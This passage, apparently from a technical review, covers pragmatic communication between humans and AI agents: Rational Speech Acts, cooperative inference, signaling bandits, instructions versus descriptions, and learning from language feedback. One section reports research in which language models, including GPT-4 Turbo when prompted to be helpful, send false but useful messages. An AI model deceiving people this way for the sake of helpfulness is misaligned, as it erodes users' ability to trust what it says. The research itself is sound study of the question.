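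The model predicts people's behavior well in small games. Goodman and Frank report an experiment in which participants saw a few geometric shapes and divided $100 among the ones a speaker might mean. The average bets correlated strongly with the model's predictions. Children don't always draw the inferences it predicts. Most five-year-olds in one study agreed that "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three had jumped. Three-year-olds do draw these inferences when the alternatives are objects they can see, which suggests that children struggle to think of the word the speaker might have used instead. An artificial agent faces the same difficulty outside the laboratory, since nobody gives it a list of the messages the human considered.

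*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that the literal listener has no clear place in Grice's account. On this view the model's speaker is naive, because addressing a purely literal listener makes sense only in a language where words convey nothing beyond their literal meaning. Goodman and Frank include the literal listener for technical reasons, since conventional meaning has to enter the model somewhere and the reasoning about reasoning has to start somewhere. But a human who knows that the agent infers more than a message literally says has a reason to speak differently, and the calculation can continue with a speaker who addresses the pragmatic listener, a listener who expects that speaker, and so on. In most of these experiments, people did no better than chance when a game required this deeper reasoning, although in one later study about 15 percent showed signs of it.

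### How often the learner recovers the meaning

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, follow the recursion to its end and measure how well it works. Their transmission index is the average chance that a learner recovers what a teacher meant:

TI = (1/n) Σₕ Σ_d P_T(d | h) × P_L(h | d)

Here n is the number of possible meanings h, P_T is the probability that the teacher picks message d to convey h, and P_L is the probability the learner assigns to h after receiving d. An index of 1 means that the learner always identifies the intended meaning. In Lewis's signaling game with equally likely states, the index is the receiver's expected payoff when it picks each act with the probability the receiver assigns to the matching state.

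Suppose the only words are "some" and "all", and the only states are "some but not all" and "all". When the state is "some but not all", a teacher who picks any true word at random always says "some", and a literal learner identifies the state half the time. When the state is "all", the teacher says each word half the time, and the learner succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. The average is 0.625. The index rises as the teacher and learner each take the other into account.

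| Teacher | Learner | Transmission index |
|---|---|---|
| Picks any true word at random | Literal | 0.625 |
| Chooses words for a literal learner | Literal | 0.667 |
| Chooses words for a literal learner | Pragmatic | 0.75 |
| Chooses words for that pragmatic learner | Pragmatic | 0.8 |
| Ten rounds of mutual adjustment | Ten rounds | 0.952 |
| Full recursion | Full recursion | 1 |

After k rounds the index is 2k/(2k + 1), so it takes fifty rounds to reach 0.99. Yang and colleagues call the value at the end of the process the cooperative index.

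They also prove when this value is 1. Suppose there are as many messages as meanings, all equally likely beforehand. The recursion ends in perfect communication if and only if there is exactly one way to give each meaning its own compatible message. Equivalently, if a table marks each incompatible pair of message and meaning with a zero, it must be possible to reorder the table so that it has no zeros on the diagonal and only zeros below it. "All" can't describe a plate with cookies left on it, so the only possible matching uses "all" for the empty plate and "some" for the other state, and the players can reach it by reasoning about each other. Lewis's game has two equally good ways to match signals with states. If the players start with no preference, this reasoning can't choose between them, and the index stays at 1/2.

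Number words meet the condition. Suppose a speaker says how many of three apples are red, and "two" literally means "at least two". Then "three" fits one state, "two" fits two, "one" fits three and "zero" fits all four. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats the Rational Speech Acts model as the first one or two steps of the full recursion. In this example, it reports an index of 0.5 for the short version and 1 for the full one, in which "two" comes to mean exactly two. The full version is also closer to how people in experiments understand number words, even though few people seem to reason through many rounds. They may have learned the exact meanings as a convention.

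### When the human may not be teaching

All these gains depend on the listener being right about how the speaker chooses what to say. An agent may mistake a careless remark for a careful hint, or make the opposite mistake. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that the first mistake is at least as harmful as the second in every common-payoff game.

Let H₀ be a literal human, who acts without regard to what the robot will learn, and let R₀ be the robot policy that does best with H₀. Let H₁ be a pedagogic human, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ would, and let R₁ be the pragmatic robot policy that does best with H₁. If U is the shared payoff, then

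U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes the inequalities from left to right:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so replacing it with R₀ can't help.
2. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so replacing it with R₁ can't help.

A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. This result requires only that the human do no worse than someone who isn't teaching.

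In the parcel game, suppose H₀ makes the remark about the Millers whatever is in the box. R₀ learns nothing from it and delivers slowly, for a payoff of 4. H₁ adds "it's fragile" when that is true, but R₀ would have delivered slowly anyway, so the payoff is still 4. R₁ takes the bare remark to mean that the parcel is sturdy. It earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 with H₁, but with H₀ it delivers every parcel quickly and earns 3.

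The theorem compares the two mistakes but doesn't show which robot to choose. In this example, the pragmatic robot gains 5.4 over the literal one if the human is teaching and loses 1 if not, so it is the better choice as long as more than about 16 percent of people mention fragility. With other payoffs, the threshold could be much higher.

Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on data from sixty people who had walked across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colors, and each color was either safe or cost 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would see their route, and they earned extra for the points the learner later scored on a different grid. They tended to visit several safe colors and sometimes looped over safe tiles to show that they were safe. A literal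 robot and a pragmatic robot each had to guess the reward function from the routes.

As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly so. The pragmatic robot was more accurate with simulated teachers who followed its model exactly, so it lost this advantage because real teachers did not follow the model. About 30 percent of them fitted the literal model better. Simulating this mixture lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90 percent, which was still higher than the literal robot's, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

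Milli and Dragan tried a blend of the literal and pedagogic models, which predicted people's routes far better than either one, but the robot's guesses did not improve. They give a small example of how this can happen. Suppose people with goal A make gesture 1 twice and gesture 2 once, while people with goal B make gesture 2 twice and gesture 3 four times. A model that matches these frequencies exactly gives gesture 2 a probability of 1/3 under either goal, so seeing that gesture doesn't help an undecided robot choose between them. A less accurate model gives gesture 2 a probability of 2/3 under goal B. The robot then leans toward B when it sees gesture 2, which is right in two cases out of three. The less accurate model helps because it makes up for the robot's mistake of treating the goals as equally likely, when B was twice as common as A. If the robot had started with the right odds,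 it would have done just as well with the accurate frequencies.

Human listeners seem to adjust to the speaker. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* reports this for reference games, in which a listener has to work out which object a child or adult speaker means.

Small disagreements about what words mean do less damage than a mistake about whether the human is teaching. Wang and colleagues prove that two partners who run the full recursion from slightly different starting assumptions end up with only slightly different codes. In their simulations, with a hundred messages and a hundred meanings, the full recursion also tolerated such differences better than a single step did. Partners who insisted more strictly on the best message were more sensitive to these differences, because even a small one could lead them to match messages with meanings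 in entirely different ways. The proofs and simulations assume that both partners are reasoning about each other, which Milli and Dragan's robot can't take for granted.

### Teaching at no cost

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the block-building task to argue for the pragmatic robot in their July 2026 paper. The partners have stacked one block on another, and each will now add one more. The low shape needs two blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1.

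A literal robot that initially gives the low shape probability b can raise that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b) after seeing the human place a block at the side. The paper calls this limit an inference ceiling, because assuming a more rational human doesn't raise it. If b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2 and the robot always completes the tall shape, even when the human wants the low one. It adds a block on top if the human placed one at the side, and at the side if the human placed one on top.

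A human who anticipates how the literal robot will respond and wants the tall shape should start with the block on top, because only that goal explains the move and the robot will almost surely respond correctly. A pragmatic robot expects this reasoning, so it takes a block at the side as proof that the human wants the low shape. Its best move is then to add a block at the side whatever the human does, so the human's block alone determines which shape they build.

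The next table gives the average payoffs when b is 1/4. The human who isn't teaching picks at random between two moves that would be equally good for someone building alone.

| | Human who teaches | Human who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2 | 1.25 |
| Literal robot | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The four payoffs are in the order that Milli and Dragan's theorem requires. The pragmatic robot is the better choice here if more than a third of people teach.

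Teaching costs the human nothing in this task, since placing the top block first is as good a way to build the tall shape as any. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac define zero-cost pedagogy as the general case. Every goal must have an action that signals it, and after that action the team must still be able to earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. A game is action-separable if two conditions hold once both players choose perfectly:

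- for each goal, the pedagogic human's best actions are not best for any other goal, so that each of them identifies one goal;
- these actions achieve zero-cost pedagogy.

In an action-separable game of any length, one round of this reasoning guarantees an optimal pair of policies. The robot becomes certain of the goal after one human action, and from then on the team earns what a fully informed team would. No pair of policies can do better, so neither player can gain by changing policy. Checking for separability and finding the signals takes a manageable amount of time, proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions.

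Many games are not action-separable. In the paperclip example, the human had to give up 0.04 to show that they were nearly indifferent. The guarantee also depends on the human being almost perfectly rational. If the robot starts out confident of the wrong goal, the human may have only a tiny reason to choose one move over another, and only a very careful human would act on it. The paper tests the method in calculations with model humans, not with people.

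Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot, even with an inaccurate model of the human, responds more to what the human does and so gives the human more control. The block task supports this. A person who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can get the right one next time by placing the other block, whereas no move will get the low shape from the literal robot. But the argument applies to people who have a chance to learn how the robot reacts, not to a first-time user whose casual move the robot takes as proof.

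### When the agent misreads a report

An agent can also be wrong about which message it received. Suppose the human always reports truthfully whether the parcel is fragile, but the agent misreads each report with probability e, taking "sturdy" for "fragile" or the reverse. An agent that trusts what it reads has an expected payoff of

0.9 × [10(1 − e) + 4e] + 0.1 × [4(1 − e) − 60e] = 9.4 − 11.8e

The agent earns 4 without a report, so the report is worth 5.4 − 11.8e to the trusting agent. That value is negative when e exceeds about 0.46.

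| Probability of misreading | Value to an agent that trusts the report | Value to an agent that knows e |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −2.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | −6.4 | 5.4 |

An agent that knows e never does worse than it would without the report. When it reads "sturdy", it works out the probability that the parcel is fragile anyway. If e is above the same threshold of 0.46, this probability is too high to risk fast delivery. When e is between 0.46 and about 0.54, the agent delivers slowly whatever it reads. When e is higher still, the report is wrong so often that the agent does best to act on the opposite of what it reads.

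Mistaking "fragile" for "sturdy" loses 64 each time, while the reverse error loses only 6. Because sturdy parcels are nine times as common, the average losses from the two kinds of error are still close, at 6.4e and 5.4e per parcel. A designer who could eliminate only one kind would gain slightly more by eliminating the first.

### Combining words with actions

People often give ambiguous instructions because they expect the listener to see what they are doing. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) describes an early system that uses both the human's words and actions as evidence. It assumes that the human has worked out a joint plan for both partners, acts on it, and mentions a few of its important steps aloud. For each possible goal, the system computes such plans and calculates how well they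 explain the human's movements. A language model estimates how likely the human's words would be as a summary of each plan. The system combines the two using Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over the goals that remain possible.

The system does not use its own past actions as evidence of what the human wants. If it counted them as part of the human's plan, it might infer from having stood still that the human wanted something that required no help.

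The main test was a puzzle in which the human wants one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors, and the assistant can fetch keys or open doors. In one problem, the human asks for a red key when there are three red keys. The assistant must infer from the human's movements which gem they want and therefore which key they need. The next table gives the averages over thirty problems. Recall is the share of the right ways to help that the assistant chose.

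| Evidence the assistant used | Probability given to the true goal | Recall | Plan length, relative to the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Words read literally | – | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| Picture and words, given to GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.26 | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.85 | – |

With four gems, a random guess would give the true goal a probability of 0.25. Watching the human's movements without hearing the instruction raised this by only 0.06. The movements were more informative when the agent also heard an instruction they could disambiguate, adding 0.19 to the probability it reached from the instruction alone.

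The second test used household tasks. In one, the human puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to infer that it should bring three of each. The full system gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the problems themselves, and the human partner carrying out the plans was simulated using the same assumptions about joint planning as the system. The method also checked every possible goal, which is feasible for four gems but not for open-ended requests. The language models in the comparison date from 2023 or earlier, so GPT-4V's poor result is weak evidence about current models.

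*Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) adds Grice's principles to the prompt of a GPT-4 agent for the same gem puzzle. The agent first checks whether an instruction is incomplete, impossible, irrelevant to the task or ambiguous. It fills in what is missing from an incomplete instruction and asks for clarification in the other three cases. When the human asks for "the red keys" and two red doors block the gem, the agent brings two keys, while a version without the principles brings one.

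Over 55 instructions, the agent with the norms chose 95.27 percent of the correct actions, compared with 74.73 percent without them. Its answers averaged 228 characters instead of 401. Its main error in classifying instructions was to treat three of the twenty clear ones as incomplete. The first author rated the answers. The two prompts also differed in their worked examples, and only the examples given with the norms labeled the violations, so some of the improvement may come from the labels.

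The two systems treat ambiguity differently. If the human asks Saad and colleagues' agent to unlock a red door and there are two, the agent asks which one. In one problem, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant couldn't tell which gem the human wanted, so it opened the door that led to two of them.

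## Telling the agent what to do or telling it what matters

In the parcel example, "deliver it slowly" is an instruction in the narrow sense, a message that names an action to take. "It is fragile" is a description, a message that states a fact about rewards or about the world. Only the description remains useful after today's delivery. Which message has the higher payoff depends on the agent's horizon, the number of decisions it will make based on that one message. Theodore Sumers and colleagues worked out how the horizon affects this comparison, then tested their answer on people.

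### Signaling bandits

In Lewis's signaling game, one act is right and the other is wrong, so a sender who gives the receiver an accurate belief also ensures the right act. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) introduces the signaling bandit, a game in which accurate beliefs don't guarantee good actions. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Each option's reward depends on features that the options share. The speaker knows what each feature is worth but can tell the listener about only one.

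The 2021 version uses colored shapes, and a later one uses mushrooms with the same values. A mushroom's reward is the value of its color plus the value of its pattern.

| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (+2) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red (0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue (−2) | −1 | −2 | −3 |

In symbols, R(a, w) = w · φ(a), where φ(a) marks each feature that mushroom a has with a 1 and every other feature with a 0, and w lists what the features are worth. The listener can see the features but doesn't know w. It picks one mushroom from a patch of three different ones, and there are 84 possible patches. A listener that always picked the best mushroom would earn 1.75 on average, and one that picked at random would average 0.

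At first, the listener considers every whole number from −2 to +2 equally likely for each feature. A message such as "green is +2" settles one of these values. The listener then chooses mushrooms with probabilities that rise with their expected reward:

π(a | u) ∝ exp(3 × expected reward of a after message u)

Every true description gives the listener the same 2.3 bits about w, because it picks out one of five equally likely values, but the rewards differ greatly. A listener who has heard "green is +2" earns an average of 1.28 across all 84 patches, and one who has heard "blue is −2" earns 0.96. One who has heard "solid is 0" earns nothing, because the listener already expected solid mushrooms to be worth 0 on average.

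Sumers and colleagues simulated three speakers with different aims. The first tries to give the listener accurate beliefs. The second decides which option is best and tries to get the listener to take it. The third tries to raise the listener's expected reward, whichever option the listener ends up taking.

| Speaker's aim | True messages | Listener takes the best option | Reward in the current patch | Average reward over all patches |
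|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| One chosen action | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Highest expected reward | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The speaker who cares only about beliefs picks a true message at random, since all true messages are equally informative in bits. The other two speakers more than double the listener's reward in the current patch, mostly by saying false things. For example, if the best option is red, "red is +2" will steer the listener toward it, but the same belief is useless or harmful in other patches. The speaker who aims for the highest reward gets the listener to the best option slightly less often than the speaker who pushes a single action. It still earns more because it also steers the listener away from very bad options.

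When the speakers had to choose one message with all nine options in view, the reward-seeking speaker told the truth more often (53 percent of the time), and the average reward over all patches rose from 0.52 to 0.95. A version of this speaker that never made a mistake always chose the true message "green is +2", partly because the scale stops at +2. If the speaker could have said "green is +3", this listener would have followed the advice slightly more reliably and earned slightly more.

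### How the horizon changes the best message

Speakers in the 2021 study could only give descriptions. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) added nine instructions the speaker could choose from, one for each kind of mushroom. A literal listener who hears "take the spotted red mushroom" takes it if it is in the patch and otherwise picks at random. The speaker can see the listener's current patch, but not the patches the listener will visit later.

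The present utility of message u in patch s is the listener's expected reward there:

U_present(u | s, w) = Σₐ π(a | u, s) R(a, w)

The future utility is the same quantity averaged over the patches that might come up:

U_future(u | w) = Σₛ P(s) U_present(u | s, w)

If the listener will make H choices, the first in the patch the speaker can see and the rest in unknown ones, its average reward per choice is

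U(u | w, s, H) = (1/H) U_present + (1 − 1/H) U_future

At H = 1 only the present patch counts. As H grows, the weight on the future approaches 1.

Suppose the visible patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a solid red one worth 0 and a striped blue one worth −3. The formulas give these average rewards per choice for four true or obedient-to-the-rules messages:

| Message | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 | Later patches only |
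|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 1.28 |

If the listener will make only one choice, the instruction is best because it identifies the right mushroom with no room for error. For two to four choices, the speaker does better to warn against blue, which helps a little in the present patch and a lot in others. For five or more, the best message is "green is +2", even though the present patch has nothing green and the listener will have to guess there. In an example from Sumers and colleagues, the speaker's message changes in the same order, from the spotted red mushroom to blue to green.

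The instruction generalizes poorly because each mushroom appears in only a third of the patches, and in the rest the listener has to guess. A listener told to take a mushroom worth r therefore earns only r/4 in an average later patch, or 0.75 for "take the spotted green one", the best of the nine. By contrast, 64 of the 84 patches contain a green mushroom.

Across all 84 starting patches, a speaker limited to instructions achieves the maximum of 1.75 at H = 1. A speaker limited to descriptions comes close, because a feature often singles out the best mushroom when there are only three. Such a feature is harder to find in a patch of five, so the advantage of instructions at short horizons grows.

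### What an instruction reveals about the speaker's goals

A literal listener learns nothing about rewards from "take the spotted red one". It changes what it does but not what it believes about w, so the message has a payoff in the present patch and carries 0 bits about the reward function. A pragmatic listener can learn more by asking which rewards would have led the speaker to give this instruction. It applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice, as in the Rational Speech Acts model, but with a speaker who wants to raise the listener's reward:

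L₁(w | s, u, H) ∝ S₁(u | w, s, H) P(w)

How broadly the listener should generalize from the instruction depends on the speaker's horizon, H. If the speaker was considering only the present patch, the spotted red mushroom is probably better than the other two there. If the speaker was also considering many later patches, the instruction suggests that spotted red mushrooms are good in general. A listener who assumes too long a horizon will apply local advice too widely, and one who assumes too short a horizon will fail to use general advice in later patches.

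In practice, nobody tells the agent what horizon the speaker has in mind. Sumers and colleagues therefore let the listener infer it along with the rewards, by summing over the possible horizons:

L₁(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H S₁(u | w, s, H) P(H) P(w)

This listener uses the form of a message as evidence of how far ahead the speaker was thinking. Speakers with short horizons favor instructions, while those with long horizons favor descriptions. The listener therefore takes an instruction as a sign that the speaker was thinking of the present patch, and generalizes from it cautiously. It takes a description as a sign that the speaker was looking further ahead.

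### Guides and tourists

To see whether people choose messages this way, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to play mushroom guides. Each guide sent one message to each of 28 tourists. The guide could see the first patch on the tourist's route and knew whether the tourist would visit zero, one or three more patches (horizons of 1, 2 and 4). The guides chose from menus of nine instructions and sixteen descriptions, and never learned how their tourists fared. Excluding people who failed comprehension or attention checks left 2,772 messages from 99 guides.

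The guides preferred to give instructions to tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions to those visiting more. This preference changed greatly between horizons of 1 and 2, while the change between 2 and 4 was barely significant. Individual habits varied, but 93 of the 99 guides used both kinds of message.

The researchers then gave these messages to several simulated listeners. The next table shows the average reward each listener earned per patch using one message. It also shows regret, the total reward a listener lost over 25 choices compared with always taking the best available mushroom. In the regret measurements, the listeners could also learn from the rewards they received.

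| Listener | Average reward from the message | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |
| Pragmatic, told the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |

The listener that inferred the horizon earned slightly more than the one that was told it. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to people not following the theory exactly. For example, a guide might describe a feature to a tourist visiting only one patch, and a listener that knew the horizon would infer too little from the message. But the difference was only 0.01, and the order reversed for regret. The gap between inferring the horizon and wrongly assuming H = 1 was much larger, at 0.11.

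These rewards are still well below the maximum of 1.75 because one message leaves most of the features unexplained. Agents can learn about the rest from experience, and the learning agents did this with Thompson sampling. Before each choice, they drew one possible set of feature values from their current beliefs, took the mushroom that would be best if those values were true, and updated their beliefs based on the reward they received. A message gave them better starting beliefs, which reduced regret by 2.72, or 22 percent, for the listener that knew the horizon.

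Experience helped more than the message here. A listener that earned 0.94 per patch and never learned from its rewards would lose about 20 over 25 choices, compared with 12.14 for the agent that had experience but no message. Sumers and colleagues chose a setting where rewards are easy to learn from. They note that the message would be more useful by comparison if rewards were noisier. The same is true of dangers such as poisonous mushrooms, which an agent can't safely learn about by trial and error.

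Following instructions helped the literal agent at the start but held it back later. Of the instructions, 57 percent named a mushroom other than the best of the nine, usually because the best one wasn't in the patch. An agent told to take solid green mushrooms kept taking them even after its own experience suggested that spotted green ones were worth more.

### Why people didn't exaggerate

The pragmatic listener's advantage came entirely from instructions. The listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.42 more than the literal one on the 1,203 instructions, but 0.07 less on the 1,569 descriptions. By these figures, a listener that read instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.97, more than any listener in the table.

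The pragmatic listener did worse on descriptions because it expected people to exaggerate. It assumes a speaker who cares only about the listener's reward, and a false message can earn more than a true one. In the example patch above, "spotted is +1" is true and earns 0.77. "Spotted is +2" is false but earns 0.99, because the listener chooses the spotted mushroom more reliably when it expects a bigger reward. The exaggeration also earns more in an average later patch, 0.64 compared with 0.56 for the true message. A pragmatic listener that hears "spotted is +1" therefore assigns substantial probability to other values, including +2. But the guides almost always gave the true value, so the literal listener was right to believe them.

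This fits Milli and Dragan's warning about assuming too much of a human speaker. The pragmatic listener did better with instructions because the literal reading gave it nothing to apply to other patches, so even a rough guess about the speaker's reasons helped. A description already applies to every patch, so a mistaken guess about the speaker could only hurt the listener's performance.

Eight extra trials may have led guides to think they were supposed to be accurate. In each, guides had to choose between a true and a false description, and the researchers excluded anyone who got more than one wrong. These trials would not have screened out people who exaggerate, because the only values on offer were −1 and +1.

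Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, took up the question with a speaker who values both truth and usefulness. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, write the speaker's objective as

U = λ × U_relevance + (1 − λ) × U_truth

U_relevance is the listener's expected reward after the message. U_truth is 1 if the message is true and −1 if it is false. The speaker considers only the reward when λ = 1 and only the truth when λ = 0.

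This speaker therefore prefers a false message to a true one only if it raises the listener's reward by more than 2(1 − λ)/λ, which is 2 when the weights are equal. In the example patch, saying "spotted is +2" instead of "spotted is +1" raises the reward by only 0.21, so even a speaker who cares a good deal about the listener's reward has no reason to exaggerate unless the weight on usefulness is above 0.90.

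The 2023 paper reports two experiments. When people could choose freely among messages, they pursued truth and usefulness together. When the two conflicted, people traded one off against the other by degree, treating neither as an absolute rule. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, the documentation for a code version of the model, lists a fitted λ of 0.55 for the free-choice experiment, 0.35 for people steered toward truth, and 0.85 for people steered toward usefulness.

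In the second experiment, people decided whether to send a given message or stay silent. They were more willing to send a false message the more helpful it was. "Red is +1," for example, is false but can keep a listener away from a bad blue mushroom. Liu and colleagues compare this to telling the time, where people often round to the nearest five minutes, but not when the person asking is setting a watch. An agent that treats every human statement as exact will therefore sometimes be wrong.

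*Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* instead measures relevance only by how much a message changes the listener's beliefs. The paper notes that neither the truth nor what the speaker believes directly affects this measure. An exaggeration that the listener believed would score as highly as a true message that changed its beliefs by the same amount. A measure like this can describe how relevant an answer seems to the person who asked, but a designer can't use it to determine whether the answer helped.

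Liu and colleagues also tested language models as the guide. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4 Turbo sent no false messages, however useful they would have been. It sent some only when the prompt told it to be helpful. Several weaker models gave more weight to usefulness when they reasoned before answering. For LLaMA 2's chat version, λ rose from 0.68 to 0.90. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

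### Routes, tips and demonstrations

The mushroom model leaves out much of what makes real instructions difficult. The speaker sends only one message, both sides already know what the words mean, and no choice affects the options that come later, so the listener never has to plan. Other studies relax these assumptions one or two at a time.

*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) studied a task that does require planning. Fifty people saw complete maps of 24 small mazes and wrote messages to help a partner find a hidden treasure. The partner could see only the nearby squares. Some messages gave steps to follow, such as "go up twice", which the researchers call policy content. Others gave the location of the goal, such as "top-left corner", which they call value content. This distinction resembles the one between instructions and descriptions,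 though most messages mixed several kinds of guidance.

To rank the messages, the researchers had a language model translate each one into a rough plan and a map of promising squares. A simulated agent then tried to reach the treasure with this guidance. A message scored well if the agent usually succeeded, found a short path and seldom had to ask for a new translation. Higher-ranked messages also helped people more in a test with 150 new participants, where each step up from bad to medium to good shortened the path by about 3.7 moves. Participants who received a message took about 7.7 fewer moves than those who had none.

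Messages with policy content led to paths of 25 moves on average, compared with 34 for messages without it. Another group of participants rated how helpful the messages were:

| Content of the message | Average helpfulness rating |
|---|---|
| Steps and location | 64 |
| Steps only | 62 |
| Location only | 25 |

This is consistent with the mushroom result, even though the partner makes dozens of moves after one message and instructions still come out ahead. The writer of the message could see the whole maze and give an instruction for every turn, while the mushroom guide could see only one patch. Instructions lose their value at long horizons only when the speaker can't foresee the later decisions. However, Zhou and colleagues didn't assign policy content at random, so messages without it may also have been vaguer in other respects.

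*Select-to-Act* (2026) models guidance as a set of tips instead of assuming a single message. Each tip helps with one stage of a task, and the set need not form a complete procedure. The agent has to work out which tip applies now. A tip can therefore be as specific as an instruction and still be useful later, as long as the agent recognizes when it applies.

People can also teach by showing. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) compared language with demonstrations in signaling bandits, with one neural network teaching another. The teacher knew what every color and shape was worth but didn't know which three objects the student would choose from. It could send either a string of ten symbols, whose meanings the two networks had to develop during training, or two examples of its own choices.

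With three colors and three shapes, students who saw demonstrations did better than students who received symbols on reward functions they hadn't met in training. With four or more of each, the students who received symbols did better, and their lead grew with the number of features. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of possible demonstrations grows faster than the number of features. Going from three colors and shapes to six raises the number of feature values from 6 to 12, but raises the number of possible sets of three objects from 84 to 7,140. Two examples cover very few of those sets, while a symbol for "red is good" applies to every red object.

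The poor result for language in the smallest game may be due more to training than to language itself. Three colors and three shapes allow only 36 reward functions, and the networks seem to have memorized the ones they trained on instead of developing a code that would work for the others. A human and an agent who already share a language would not have this problem.

Demonstrations can also supplement words. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) gave agents 43 tasks described in ordinary language. With the description alone, the agents completed 77 percent of them. Adding a plain log of someone's actions raised this to 86 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant. Organizing the same kind of demonstration into a hierarchy of steps raised completion from 77 to 91 percent, a significant gain, with six tasks changing from failure to success and none from success to failure.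 Demonstrations did not help when the task description was already precise.

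## How the content of feedback changes the speed of learning

The mushroom guides sent one message before the tourist had done anything. People also give feedback, which is a comment on what an agent has just tried, such as "that's wrong", "the second step is wrong" or "use the smaller key there". Because a person can give feedback after every attempt, we can measure its value by how many attempts the agent needs before it gets things right.

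### Learning without seeing the reward

In most models of trial-and-error learning, the agent sees a numerical reward after each action. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, remove the number. In each round of their model, Learning from Language Feedback, the agent acts, earns a reward it doesn't see, and reads some text about what it did. Its regret over T rounds is:

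Regret(T) = Σₜ [r(best action) − r(aₜ)]

A hypothesis, written η, describes the task completely enough to determine the reward of every action and the feedback that action would receive. For a film recommender, it might describe the user's tastes. One hypothesis is true, but the agent doesn't know which.

The human in this model gives feedback by a fixed rule that depends on the task and the action, rather than choosing what to say as a player would. The agent therefore does not need to model why the human used these words over others.

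The agent learns using a hypothesis verifier, which checks whether feedback contradicts a hypothesis. The verifier assigns a loss ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1 to each combination of action a, feedback o and hypothesis η. A loss of 0 means only that the feedback does not contradict the hypothesis, which may still be wrong.

Xu and colleagues use the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The agent calls heads or tails, and the feedback is "match" or "miss". The verifier gives a hypothesis a loss of 1 if the feedback would be impossible under it and 0 otherwise. If the agent calls heads and the feedback is "match", the probability of heads can't be 0. But both outcomes are possible with 0.1 and 0.5, so this verifier can't distinguish between those two, however often the agent plays. A comment that the coin seems to favor tails would let a suitable verifier reject 0.5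 at once.

The richer comment still doesn't raise the payoff here, because calling tails is at least as good as calling heads under all three hypotheses.

### Counting what the feedback leaves open

Xu and colleagues measure how hard a task is to learn by adapting the eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013 for agents that see their rewards. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which the rewards of earlier actions never determine the reward of the next. Xu and colleagues' version, the transfer eluder dimension, applies to agents that read feedback instead, and is the length of the longest sequence in which the feedback on earlier actions never determines the reward of the next.

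Formally, an action a is ε-dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every two possible reward functions r and r′ that nearly agree on the earlier actions also nearly agree on a:

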